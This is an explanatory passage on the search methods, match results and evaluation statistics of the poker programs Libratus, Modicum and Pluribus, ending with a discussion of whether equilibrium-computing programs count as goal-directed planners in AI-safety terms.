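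In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by an average of 492 mbb/game. Only 11 of the professionals finished the requested 3,000 hands. After an adjustment for luck, DeepStack led all 11, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm point out that these players did not specialize in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs. But it ran on a single consumer graphics card and took an average of three seconds per action.

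### What the search optimizes

When Libratus solves a subgame safely, it computes a strategy that limits what any opponent could win with any hand. The calculation doesn't consider whether this particular opponent bluffs too often or is afraid of losing a large pot, as a human professional might. The payments come from self-play, and the allowance for mistakes depends on what a mistake would cost, whether or not this opponent has ever made one. Even the unsafe step at the start of the third round assumes only that the opponent has followed the blueprint.

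The search looks ahead only to the end of the current hand. It chooses probabilities for its actions based on the chips each player would win or lose at the hand's possible endings. The match score is not part of the calculation, so Libratus would look for the same guarantee whether it was a million chips ahead or behind.

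## Depth-limited search and six players in Pluribus

Libratus searches only late in a hand because it always calculates to the end. Doing so takes much more computation with six players, since subgames grow exponentially with the number of players. Brown and Sandholm think useful search on the flop with more than three players would probably be infeasible if it had to reach the end of the hand. Pluribus therefore stops some of its searches partway, as chess programs do. It is then hard to work out what a position at the stopping point is worth.

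### Why chess-style lookahead fails

A chess program looks some number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches by estimating the result if both sides play perfectly from there. It then picks the move that leads to the best score. If the scores were exact, that move would be optimal.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which Player 1 chooses first and hides the choice from Player 2. Suppose Player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that Player 2 will choose each option a third of the time, as in the equilibrium. Rock, paper and scissors then all score zero on average, so the search may settle on always playing rock. That would do no harm if Player 2 kept choosing at random, but Player 2 can switch to paper and win every round.

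The score for rock was wrong because it didn't depend on how often Player 1 plays rock, which affects Player 2's best reply. A chess program doesn't need such frequencies.

A search that broke ties by choosing evenly would happen to get this game right. In *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos use a variant where it would get the wrong answer. Whenever either player chooses scissors, the winner gets two points from the loser instead of one. The equilibrium is now to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Every move again scores zero on average against that mixture, so the search can't work out the proportions from the scores. Choosing evenly would lose an average of a third of a point per round to someone who always played rock.

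### Continuation strategies

Their remedy, published in 2018, lets the opponent choose at the depth limit among a few *continuation strategies*, each a way of playing the rest of the game. The score depends on the choice. The opponent must choose the same strategy in all positions they can't tell apart. Otherwise they could answer rock with paper and paper with scissors, as if they had seen Player 1's move.

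The variant with two-point scissors is a small example of the effect. Player 2 chooses between the equilibrium mixture and three altered versions. Each altered version multiplies the probability of one move by five, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The table gives Player 1's average score per round.

| Player 1's move | Equilibrium | More rock | More paper | More scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
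| Rock | 0 | 0 | −0.62 | 0.89 |
| Paper | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1.23 | 1.23 | 0 |

Always playing rock now loses 0.62 points per round, because Player 2 can pick the version with more paper. To avoid losing to any version, Player 1 must play paper at least twice as often as scissors, rock at least as often as paper, and rock at most twice as often as scissors. Only the 40-40-20 mixture meets all three conditions, so a search one move deep finds the equilibrium.

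Brown, Sandholm and Amos prove that in two-player zero-sum games, solving the game only up to a depth limit gives part of an equilibrium for the whole game if two conditions hold. The opponent must be able to choose any non-random strategy for the rest of the game, and the scores at the depth limit must assume that the searching player follows an equilibrium strategy from there. A search that begins partway through a hand also needs limits on what each opposing hand can earn, much like the payments in Libratus.

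A real program can't meet these conditions. Nobody knows an exact equilibrium for no-limit hold'em, so the scores come from a blueprint, and the opponent gets a short list of strategies instead of all of them. Even a short list allows many combinations, because the opponent chooses separately at each information set where the search stops. With ten strategies and a hundred such information sets, there are 10<sup>100</sup> combinations.

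One way to make the list is to bias the blueprint towards a particular action, as in the table. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, a biased version would do as well against it as the blueprint itself, because a player at equilibrium mixes only actions that are equally good. Each version is therefore a strategy a competent opponent might use. The other way is to start with only the blueprint on the list. The computer solves the shortened game, calculates an approximate best response to the solution, and adds that response to the list. It repeats these steps until the list is long enough.

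Brown, Sandholm and Amos tested the method on a version of hold'em that ends after the flop, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. One player opened with a bet of three quarters of the pot, which the abstraction didn't include. With a single continuation strategy, searching for a response was worse than rounding the bet. With more strategies, searching was much better, and with 16 the result was close to what the program would have achieved if the abstraction had included the bet. Searching to the end of the game would have been slightly better, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times larger.

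### Modicum

They then used the method in Modicum, a program for heads-up no-limit hold'em that runs on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, roughly what a laptop has. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours. Modicum searches from the start of the hand. At the end of the first round, the opponent has ten continuation strategies, generated by repeatedly computing best responses. At the end of the second round, it has four: the blueprint and versions biased towards folding, calling and raising. From the third round on, Modicum searches to the end of the hand.

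Modicum played against Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer competition. Baby Tartanian8's strategy had taken about 2 million core-hours to compute, and Slumbot's about 250,000. Neither bot searches during play. The table gives Modicum's results in mbb/game, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
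| Search with one continuation strategy | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, most of the improvement came from adding search, and the extra continuation strategies turned a narrow loss into a narrow win. Against Slumbot, the last two intervals overlap, so that result alone doesn't show that the extra strategies helped. Brown, Sandholm and Amos tried to avoid bet sizes that either opponent would have had to round, so Modicum was not designed to profit from rounding errors. They think Modicum is probably weaker than Libratus, but it needed less than 0.1% of Libratus's computing resources.

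DeepStack also searches to a limited depth, but its networks estimate values for a particular pair of ranges. The ranges change as the search adjusts its strategy, so the program has to query the network repeatedly, about 500 times in a typical calculation. Each estimate takes more than 2,000 numbers as input. Brown, Sandholm and Amos also tried a network in Modicum, with 34 numbers as input and four as output, one per continuation strategy. The search needs to query it only once for each stopping point. This version lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 mbb/game, a somewhat worse result than the version that played out sample hands. DeepStack's approach has the advantage of not needing a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium.

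### How Pluribus chooses an action

Pluribus plays from its blueprint in the first round, except when an opponent makes an unusual raise and no more than four players remain. It always searches from the flop on. A first-round search stops at the end of the round. A search on the flop stops at the turn card or after the second raise, whichever comes first, if more than two players began the round. All other searches run to the end of the hand.

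At the depth limit, each player still in the hand picks one of four continuation strategies without seeing the others' choices. Brown and Sandholm list the unaltered blueprint and three versions that multiply the probability of folding, calling or raising by five, then rescale the probabilities to total 100%. For example, if the blueprint folds 25% of the time, calls 50% and raises 25%, the version biased towards folding folds 62.5% of the time, calls 25% and raises 12.5%. (Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), gives the number of strategies as five.) The computer plays out the rest of the hand with the chosen strategies to estimate the payoffs. If Pluribus bluffed too often before the limit, its simulated opponents could call more often after it.

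In Modicum, only the opponent could choose a continuation, while the searching player had to follow the blueprint. This gave the opponent too much power and made the program play too defensively. In Pluribus, the searching player can choose one too.

Each search produces a strategy for every hand Pluribus could hold, because how often it should bluff depends on its range, the full set of hands it might have. Pluribus tracks this range as it would appear to an observer who knows its strategy but can't see its cards. All 1,326 possible two-card hands start out equally likely, and Pluribus updates their probabilities after each betting round using Bayes' rule. Suppose two hands were equally likely, and its strategy raises with one 90% of the time and with the other 30%. After a raise, the first hand is three times as likely as the second. Once the search is done, Pluribus picks an action at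 random according to the strategy's probabilities for the hand it actually holds.

Pluribus tracks its opponents' ranges in the same way, but without access to their strategies. It calculates the ranges as if each opponent had followed the strategy it computed for that seat. This is unsafe search, so opponents who play differently could exploit Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm chose it partly because it gets better results in direct play and partly because it is faster. In the six-player game it is about four times faster, since the computer can ignore the many hands that a player would already have folded.

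To reduce the risk, Pluribus starts each search at the beginning of the current betting round instead of at the latest action. The search can then allow for opponents who have played differently at any point in the round. If an opponent bets an amount that the search didn't include, Pluribus adds it and searches the round again.

Going back like this creates a problem when Pluribus has already acted. Suppose two raises are equally good, and one search always chooses the smaller while the next always chooses the larger. If Pluribus has already made the smaller raise, the second search could produce a nonsensical strategy for the play that follows it. Pluribus therefore fixes the probabilities of the actions it has already taken with its actual cards. The strategies for its other possible hands, and for its opponents, can still change.

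Brown and Sandholm call depth-limited search the most important improvement behind six-player play. They estimate that it cut the computation and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). They didn't measure how much each improvement affected results against people, because playing enough hands to do so would have cost too much.

### What equilibrium no longer guarantees

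In NYU Tandon's *No limit*, Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, says that going from two players to six is "actually a big deal", though it may seem incremental. The main reason is that an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that the person playing it won't lose on average.

In two-player poker, an opponent who can't gain by switching strategies can't make you lose more by switching either. With three players, an opponent's switch can lose them one chip and lose you two, with the third player winning all three. Two opponents who switch together may both profit at your expense. Brown and Sandholm had given this kind of problem as a reason to study the two-player game, where opponents can't collude and a mediocre player can't look good just because a bad third player loses to them.

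Equilibria are also harder to find. For two-player games that aren't zero-sum, no known algorithm finds an equilibrium in time that grows only as a fixed power of the game's size. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because adding a passive third player, as in the café example, turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. Even approximating an equilibrium is hard in general. According to Brown and Sandholm, the best algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games with more than two players can handle only a few strategies per player.

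Even if every player computes an equilibrium independently, their combined strategies might not form one. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are evenly spaced at equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such arrangements, so players who each choose one independently may not end up evenly spaced.

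*Let's Read*, an online commentary on the Pluribus paper, describes a version of the Lemonade Stand Game with three sellers and twelve places around an island, numbered like a clock. Four arrangements space the sellers evenly. Suppose one seller goes to 12, expecting the arrangement 12, 4 and 8. Another goes to 5, expecting 1, 5 and 9, and the third goes to 10, expecting 2, 6 and 10. Each has followed an equilibrium, but not the same one. The seller at 12 is only two places from the nearest rival and could increase this to three by moving to 1, but no seller can create an even arrangement alone. Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, in *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, report that nine teams entered each of the 2009 and 2010 tournaments. The organizers' question was how to cooperate and with whom.

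Two players in a zero-sum game never have this problem, because each player's guarantee holds whichever equilibrium strategy the other one picks.

### Aiming to beat people

Brown and Sandholm conclude that it isn't clear what a program for a game like six-player poker should aim for. They decided to build one that consistently beats people in practice, including elite professionals, whether or not it satisfies any particular game-theoretic definition.

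"Near-equilibrium" is a looser description of Pluribus than of Libratus. The method behind Libratus approaches an equilibrium of the abstraction, and a theorem limits the exploitability of its search if the estimates are good. Pluribus has neither guarantee, and with six players even a strategy close to equilibrium wouldn't ensure good results.

With any number of players, counterfactual regret minimization still drives average regret toward zero. It also eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and then any that become so once those are gone. This rules out some bad play but falls far short of showing that a strategy can beat professionals, which has to be tested in matches.

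The methods may work in six-player poker partly because most hands don't involve six players for long. Good players fold most hands at their first decision, so few players usually remain by the flop. When only two are left, the rest of the hand is much like the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm note that solving it would then give an optimal strategy from that point on, provided the estimated ranges were right. A reader commenting on *Let’s Read* suggests it also helps that poker players don't cooperate much. Both explanations are plausible, but they would apply less well to a game that depends on alliances.

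### What the programs cost

The blueprint for Pluribus took 12,400 core-hours to compute, which would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors with 28 cores in total, and each search took between 1 and 33 seconds. Against copies of itself, it averaged 20 seconds per hand, about twice as fast as professionals usually play. Brown and Sandholm note that the Go program AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

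Carnegie Mellon University reports that Libratus used around 15 million core-hours of computation, and 1,400 cores during play. Brown and Sandholm give a total of about 25 million core-hours, including 13 million for experiments and evaluation. That leaves 12 million for the blueprint, the subgame solving and the improvements made overnight during the match.

The core-hour figure for Pluribus covers only its blueprint, so the fairest comparison is with the 6 million core-hours for Libratus's blueprint, nearly 500 times as many. Much of the difference comes from how the programs use their blueprints. Libratus usually played the flop directly from its blueprint, which therefore had to be very detailed there, while Pluribus could use a coarse one because it always searched on the flop.

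## The matches against professionals and what the agents knew of their opponents

Nobody can calculate how exploitable Libratus or Pluribus is in the full game, so the evidence that they play better than people comes from three matches against professionals, one for Libratus and two for Pluribus. In each match, the professionals could study how the program played, but the program made little or no use of their playing patterns.

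### The Libratus match

In January 2017, Libratus played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou at a casino in Pittsburgh. All four specialized in the two-player game, and Les and Kim had been on the team that beat Claudico in 2015. The match lasted 120,000 hands over 20 days.

The chips had no cash value, as Card Player noted, but the professionals shared a prize pool of $200,000. Brown and Sandholm explain that each player received at least $20,000, and that the other $120,000 was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Aupperlee reports in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that the payments ranged from $20,000 to about $75,000. The prize money gave the players a reason to take the match seriously, but it rewarded them for beating each other rather than Libratus. Whoever was in last place could also gamble without risking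 a smaller payment, since an even worse result would still have paid $20,000.

Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Its win rate was 147 mbb/game, about three times the rate that Provost and colleagues give for strong professionals. Libratus also beat each of the four professionals individually.

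If the hands were independent, the p-value would be 0.0002, meaning that a program only as good as its opponents would win by this much about twice in 10,000 such matches. The hands were not strictly independent, because both sides changed their play during the match, but the margin is large enough that this hardly matters. Brown and Sandholm offer the figure mainly to give a sense of the variance.

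Libratus won most of its money late in the match. South China Morning Post's *The world's best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again* reported that the professionals were $193,000 behind at one point but had cut this to about $50,000 by the end of the sixth day. Libratus's lead after those roughly 28,000 hands was only 18 mbb/game, but it won about 186 mbb/game over the remaining 92,000.

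Luck, rather than the improvements Libratus made overnight, could explain much of the difference between the two periods. The published p-value implies a standard deviation of around 14 big blinds per hand, which gives the difference a standard error of nearly 100 mbb/game. The professionals also got tired. Near the end, Kim told Engadget (*How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*, 2017) that he had played badly the day before and made a lot of big mistakes.

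### How AIVAT removes luck

The Claudico match had already shown that poker results take many hands to become conclusive. Claudico lost by more than 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. The paper introduced the action-informed value assessment tool, which gets more information out of each hand. Brown and Sandholm later used it for Pluribus.

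The first is for the cards. Suppose Pluribus needs a heart on the river to complete a flush, which happens 20% of the time. Suppose also that its position is worth an estimated 900 chips if the heart comes and −100 if it does not. Before the card, the position is worth 0.2 × 900 + 0.8 × (−100) = 100 chips. If the heart comes, AIVAT subtracts 800 chips from Pluribus's result for the hand, and if it does not, AIVAT adds 200. In general, the correction is

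$$\sum_a \Pr(a)\,u(a) - u(o),$$

where the sum runs over everything that could have happened, $u$ is the estimated value afterwards and $o$ is what did happen.

The corrections average zero (in this example, 0.2 × (−800) + 0.8 × 200 = 0), even if the estimates are poor. If the estimated value of the position after a heart were far off, the corrections would remove less of the luck, but they would not favour either side. A player therefore cannot look better by adapting their play to the method.

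The second adjustment treats the program's own random choices in the same way. If the program's strategy was to call 70% of the time and raise 30%, and a raise turned out well, part of that result was luck too. Burch and colleagues were the first to correct for this, as earlier methods corrected only for the cards and for actions that end the hand.

The third uses the fact that opponents cannot see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever it held, as long as it made the same bets. AIVAT therefore replaces the actual result with an average over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each that way. If Pluribus bluffs and an opponent calls with two kings, the average also includes the strong hands with which Pluribus would have made the same bet.

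AIVAT cannot remove the luck in the opponents' own random choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them. Even so, in tests on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, it cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips per hand to 8, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands to be equally conclusive.

### Pluribus against five professionals, and five copies against one

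In the first Pluribus experiment, one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. Brown and Sandholm chose the five each day from a group of 13, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. The group included all four of Libratus's opponents. The players did not know who else was taking part, but each kept the same alias throughout, so they could track how every other player behaved, including Pluribus.

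The professionals shared $50,000, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on performance. None of them knew the others' scores, so they had no reason to gamble to overtake somebody, as the losing players in the Libratus match did. But the sums were small for people who had won millions, and it is hard to know whether they concentrated as they would have with their own money at stake.

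In the second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, co-author of the bluffing analysis described earlier, each played 5,000 hands. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better got another $2,000. The copies could not deliberately work together against the human, because Pluribus has no information about who is in the other seats.

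The table gives the results in mbb/game after the AIVAT corrections.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's advantage | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Elias and Ferguson together | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

These p-values give the chance of a result at least this good for Pluribus if it were only breaking even. A two-tailed test would also count equally large losses, which would double the p-values. The p-value against five professionals would then be about 0.056, just missing the usual 5% threshold. A one-tailed test is defensible because the question was whether Pluribus makes a profit. The 95% confidence interval around the win rate of 48 mbb/game runs from about −1 to 97. Taken alone, this experiment is decent evidence that Pluribus wins,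 but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

The second experiment comes close to a direct test of equilibrium. A sixth copy of Pluribus would average zero at that table, because all six seats would have the same strategy. A human who won money there in the long run would therefore have found a profitable way to deviate, which an equilibrium rules out. Neither player did, but two people playing 5,000 hands each had limited opportunity to find one, and Ferguson's loss is not statistically significant by itself. Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have lost less than the other player because of luck, skill or a cautious habit of folding in unfamiliar spots.

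Pluribus lost chips against the five professionals, although Brown says in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that when it sat down with humans "it was making a lot of money." *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports a raw result of −70 mbb/game, with a standard error of 88, which amounts to a loss of 700 big blinds over 10,000 hands.

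The two figures are compatible, because the 95% interval around the raw result runs from about −240 to +100, which includes 48. The corrections shrank the standard error from 88 to 25, so the 10,000 corrected hands are about as informative as 124,000 uncorrected ones, roughly the length of the Libratus match. But the claim to have beaten five professionals depends entirely on the corrections. Outsiders can't reproduce them because the full method requires the probabilities behind each of Pluribus's actions, which are not public. With corrections for the cards alone, Kim and Sandholm got results between −98 and −22, with standard errors of 75 to 99, too imprecise to confirm or contradict the published result.

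Kim and Sandholm also found a way to abuse AIVAT. The method is unbiased whatever value estimates it uses, provided someone chooses them before seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm deliberately fitted the estimates to the Pluribus data afterwards. One set had all 14 players, including Pluribus, winning more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because they could only win from each other. With other sets, they could show at extremely high levels of statistical significance that any given player had won, and also that the same player had lost.

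They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say the original Pluribus results were correct. Sandholm helped build Pluribus, so this is not an independent check. On balance, the evidence that Pluribus beats professionals is good, but clearly weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

### What Libratus did overnight

Halfway through the match, Chou said that every time the professionals found a weakness in Libratus, "it learns from us and the weakness disappears the next day" (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). According to Engadget, some of the players suspected that Libratus was playing differently against each of them or adapting to their styles during play.

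Many press accounts gave the same explanation. The summary at the top of Neuroscience News' *Inner Workings of Poker Champ AI Revealed* (2017) attributes the victory to "identifying their play style, strengths and weaknesses", although the university press release reprinted below it gives a different explanation. eTeknix's *AI Wipes the Floor with Four Poker Pros* says Libratus made decisions based on flaws it had detected in its opponents' game. Even the editors' summary that *Science* published with the Libratus paper includes the phrase "learning from its opponent".

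Libratus did use data from the match, but only a small part of it, and for a different purpose. Brown and Sandholm call this part of the program the *self-improver*. It worked as follows:

1. At the end of each day, it counted the bet sizes that the four professionals had used in the first betting round, adding all four together.
2. It picked three sizes to work on, based on how often the players had used each one and how far it was from the nearest size in the blueprint.
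3. Overnight, the supercomputer calculated an equilibrium strategy for the play that follows each of those bets.
4. By morning, if a calculation had settled down well enough, Libratus added the new size and the strategy for it to the blueprint.

The computer could handle about three holes in 24 hours, and Aupperlee reports that big ones sometimes took more than one night. It used the same kind of calculation that had produced the blueprint, playing both sides as well as it could. It did not use the professionals' cards or any record of how often they folded or bluffed. Because it pooled the four players' bets, it also could not have produced a separate approach to each player.

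Libratus used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its blueprint, then used self-play to work out how to fill them. A new strategy that is close to equilibrium works against anyone who makes the same bets, including players Libratus has never faced. In the university's announcement of the result, Sandholm says that earlier researchers had typically tried to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, whereas this work was about "fixing holes in our own strategy."

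The one exception was a second version of the calculation for new bet sizes. The normal version also let the simulated opponent choose a standard size, but this one did not. The standard size matters because a real opponent might make the unusual bet only with certain hands, such as their strongest, and an ordinary bet with the rest. The strategy calculated without it suits an opponent who makes the unusual bet with every hand they want to bet, but it could do very badly against someone more selective.

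Brown and Sandholm call this version riskier "and even exploitative". Libratus used it only if the opponent actually chose that bet size most of the time. This rule is a small piece of opponent modelling because it depends on an observed habit, so they claim only that, "to a first approximation", Libratus did not exploit its opponents.

### The professionals' search for weaknesses

The professionals themselves modelled their opponent extensively. Every evening the university gave them the day's hands, and they spent hours looking for patterns in how Libratus played. After a good sixth day, they decided to try reraising with every hand before the flop. Les told Engadget they had reason to think one particular reraise size would work well against the program. Kim called the plan a "crazy strategy we would never do online."

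Reraising with every hand failed badly, though Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky. The tactic meant putting in a lot of money with bad cards, which loses to a near-equilibrium strategy even if the program doesn't adapt. The self-improver could also have picked up the pattern, since the professionals were making one unusual bet very often in the first round. Nobody has published a list of the bet sizes Libratus added, so we can't tell how much each of these factors mattered.

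Kim could not tell either. He told Aupperlee that every hole the players found "wasn't a hole, it was just us being wrong the whole time", or Libratus had patched it. The first possibility got too little attention at the time. A few thousand hands a day is far too few to show a real weakness clearly, so some of the weaknesses that seemed to disappear overnight had probably never existed.

The players, who mostly played online, also lacked their usual software for displaying statistics on each opponent. McAulay told Engadget that without those statistics "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not", for example when wondering whether Libratus had started folding less.

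Libratus was also hard to read because it chose at random among many bet sizes. Kim estimated that it used 10 or 15, while a person usually uses one or two, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*. Sandholm told Engadget that they ranged from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, sizes that poker books treat as mistakes. Nautilus quotes Kim as saying at one point that it was as if Libratus could see his cards. A well-balanced strategy can give that impression, because a player who can beat only a bluff does no better by calling than by folding, and either choice will often look as if the program had anticipated it.

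Sandholm noticed that the professionals became more aggressive early in the hand as the match went on. He thought they wanted to avoid the last two rounds, where Libratus recalculated its strategy. But the self-improver was adding bet sizes in the first round.

Pluribus did not adapt even this much. Brown and Sandholm say that it played a fixed strategy and did not adjust to its opponents' observed tendencies. It estimated their ranges from its own strategy, so it would have treated a reckless player and a timid one the same way if they made the same bets. Over the 12 days, the humans could use the aliases to learn how Pluribus played. Its results stayed fairly steady throughout, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that nobody found a weakness worth exploiting.

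### Why the programs left exploitation out

A player who ignores an opponent's habits gives up money, as someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often does against an opponent who always plays rock. But a player who responds by always playing paper loses every round once the opponent switches to scissors. Similarly, a program that learned to counter the professionals' constant reraises would have been vulnerable if the four had gone back, without warning, to reraising only with strong hands.

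A program can also play a strategy between an equilibrium and a best response to a model of its opponent. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes one such strategy, the *restricted Nash response*. The program assumes that the opponent will follow the model with probability $p$ and will otherwise be free to play anything, including the best reply to the program. It then computes an equilibrium of the game under that assumption. The higher $p$ is, the more the program relies on its model.

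Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work this out by hand. If the model is "always rock", the solutions are:

| Trust in the model ($p$) | Strategy | Average win against always-rock | Average loss to a worst-case opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The strategy in the middle row gets two thirds of the possible profit for one third of the risk. It never plays scissors, the one move that loses to rock, but it keeps enough rock to limit the damage if the opponent switches to scissors. Compromises like this can be worthwhile, but the profit depends on having the right model of the opponent.

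Modelling an opponent accurately is difficult in poker. Brown and Sandholm write that a program could in principle start with an equilibrium strategy and gradually shift towards exploiting the weaknesses it observes, but in 2019 they thought that existing techniques needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games. In the Libratus match, for example, the program played an average of 30,000 hands against each opponent, but these were spread over a vast number of different situations, and the opponents met every night to change their approach.

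In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm showed how to exploit an opponent without taking on any overall risk. They use *gift* to mean what an opponent gives away by making a mistake that loses money even against an equilibrium strategy. For example, a player in Kuhn poker who calls a bet with the jack, the lowest card, is certain to lose two chips instead of the one they would lose by folding. A player who keeps track of these gifts can safely depart from equilibrium as long as the most they could lose by doing so is no more than they have gained from gifts so far. Even if the opponent then exploits that departure, the player still averages at least what the equilibrium strategy guarantees.

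This works only in games where such mistakes are possible. Rock-paper-scissors has none, so nobody can safely exploit even a player who always chooses rock. Poker has many, but strong players may rarely make large ones, and a program often cannot recognize a mistake because the cards stay hidden when a hand ends in a fold.

Libratus uses similar accounting to allow for an opponent's earlier mistakes in a hand, but it uses this allowance only for defence. A safe exploiter would use the allowance to attack a habit it had observed in that particular opponent, and Libratus kept almost no record of such habits.

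## Whether computing an equilibrium is steering towards outcomes

Whether Libratus and Pluribus steer towards outcomes depends partly on which piece of the system we look at. Outcome-steering means choosing actions because of their predicted results, and both programs spend nearly all their computing time comparing predicted payoffs. But they beat professionals while ignoring nearly everything about each player as an individual, and a program that doesn't try to predict a particular opponent seems to be doing something other than steering, which may look reassuring to someone worried about goal-directed AI.

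### The case for a difference in kind

Against a player who always chooses rock, a program that steers towards winning would choose paper. An equilibrium program forgoes that profit because it solves a different problem. The steering program looks for

$$\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1, \hat\sigma_2),$$

where $\hat\sigma_2$ is its prediction of how this opponent plays. The equilibrium program looks for

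$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2),$$

the strategy that does best against whichever opponent is worst for it. The solution is a guarantee that covers all opponents, and it doesn't require any particular event at the table, such as this person folding. (Pluribus, at a six-player table, has no such guarantee.)

Predicted payoffs also don't determine what an equilibrium player does on a given hand. In Kuhn poker, betting the jack and checking it have the same expected payoff for Player 2 at equilibrium. Player 2 therefore chooses between them at random, betting the jack one time in three, and the payoffs explain only that rate.

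The time horizon also matters, because MIRI's argument concerns long tasks, in which a system does better if it keeps running and gathers resources. In the research format, a poker program has nothing to gather, because the stacks reset after every hand and the calculation counts no payoffs beyond that hand.

Finally, much of the play comes from a fixed table. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players. One works out the best move from the rules each time, assuming best play from both sides. The other looks up each position in a giant table, as Libratus usually does in the first two betting rounds. Shah's intuition is that the first player is more goal-driven, even though the two play identically. They would play differently in an unfamiliar situation. For example, if three in a row suddenly lost the game, the first player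 could start avoiding lines, while the second would go on completing them.

### The case that it is planning in a small model

Counterfactual regret minimization consists almost entirely of comparing outcomes. Each regret is a difference in expected payoff over the possible endings of a hand, and an action gains probability only because it led to more chips in simulation than the alternatives did. This is close to the definition of outcome-steering, in which a prediction leads to a choice.

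The resemblance is even closer on the turn and river. When an opponent bets an amount that its precomputed strategy does not cover, Libratus builds a model of the rest of the hand, compares the ways the hand could go, and acts on the result. A chess program does something similar, and MIRI counts Stockfish as goal-oriented. Hidden cards make the possibilities harder to compare, but it is hard to see why the process would not still be planning.

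The worst-case objective doesn't obviously distinguish computing an equilibrium from steering towards outcomes either. Somebody who designs a bank vault for the most skilled burglar imaginable is making a pessimistic assumption about burglars, but is still trying to keep the money in the vault.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is the best-known advocate of viewing such systems this way. In a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he argued that human minds can steer the future because something inside them resembles *consequentialist* planning, the choice of actions for their consequences, and that even a poor resemblance can be enough. By that standard a poker solver is an unusually pure example, since it has no habits or emotions mixed in with the calculation.

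*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that systems much less general than people had expected have solved several of AI's "grand challenges", such as chess. Libratus and Pluribus fit this pattern. But Yudkowsky can accept this, because a system can plan in the way he describes and still be narrow.

The two sides disagree more about how planning develops. Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, expects AI systems' heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they produce the kind of plans Yudkowsky calls consequentialist. He thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change. Poker can't settle this, because Brown and Sandholm programmed planning into these systems, so it didn't develop out of heuristics.

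Shah has also criticized how people sometimes argue that advanced AI will pursue goals. They cite theorems about rational choice, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his objection in two steps: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. A poker player who folds every hand, for example, maximizes the number of hands folded. So we can't infer anything about a program's goals merely from the fact that its play maximizes something.

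The commenter accepts this logic but thinks Shah misses a connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The usual illustration of a connection is a trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps, the trader has the original fruit and three pennies fewer. Training that scores a system on its results tends to eliminate such circular preferences.

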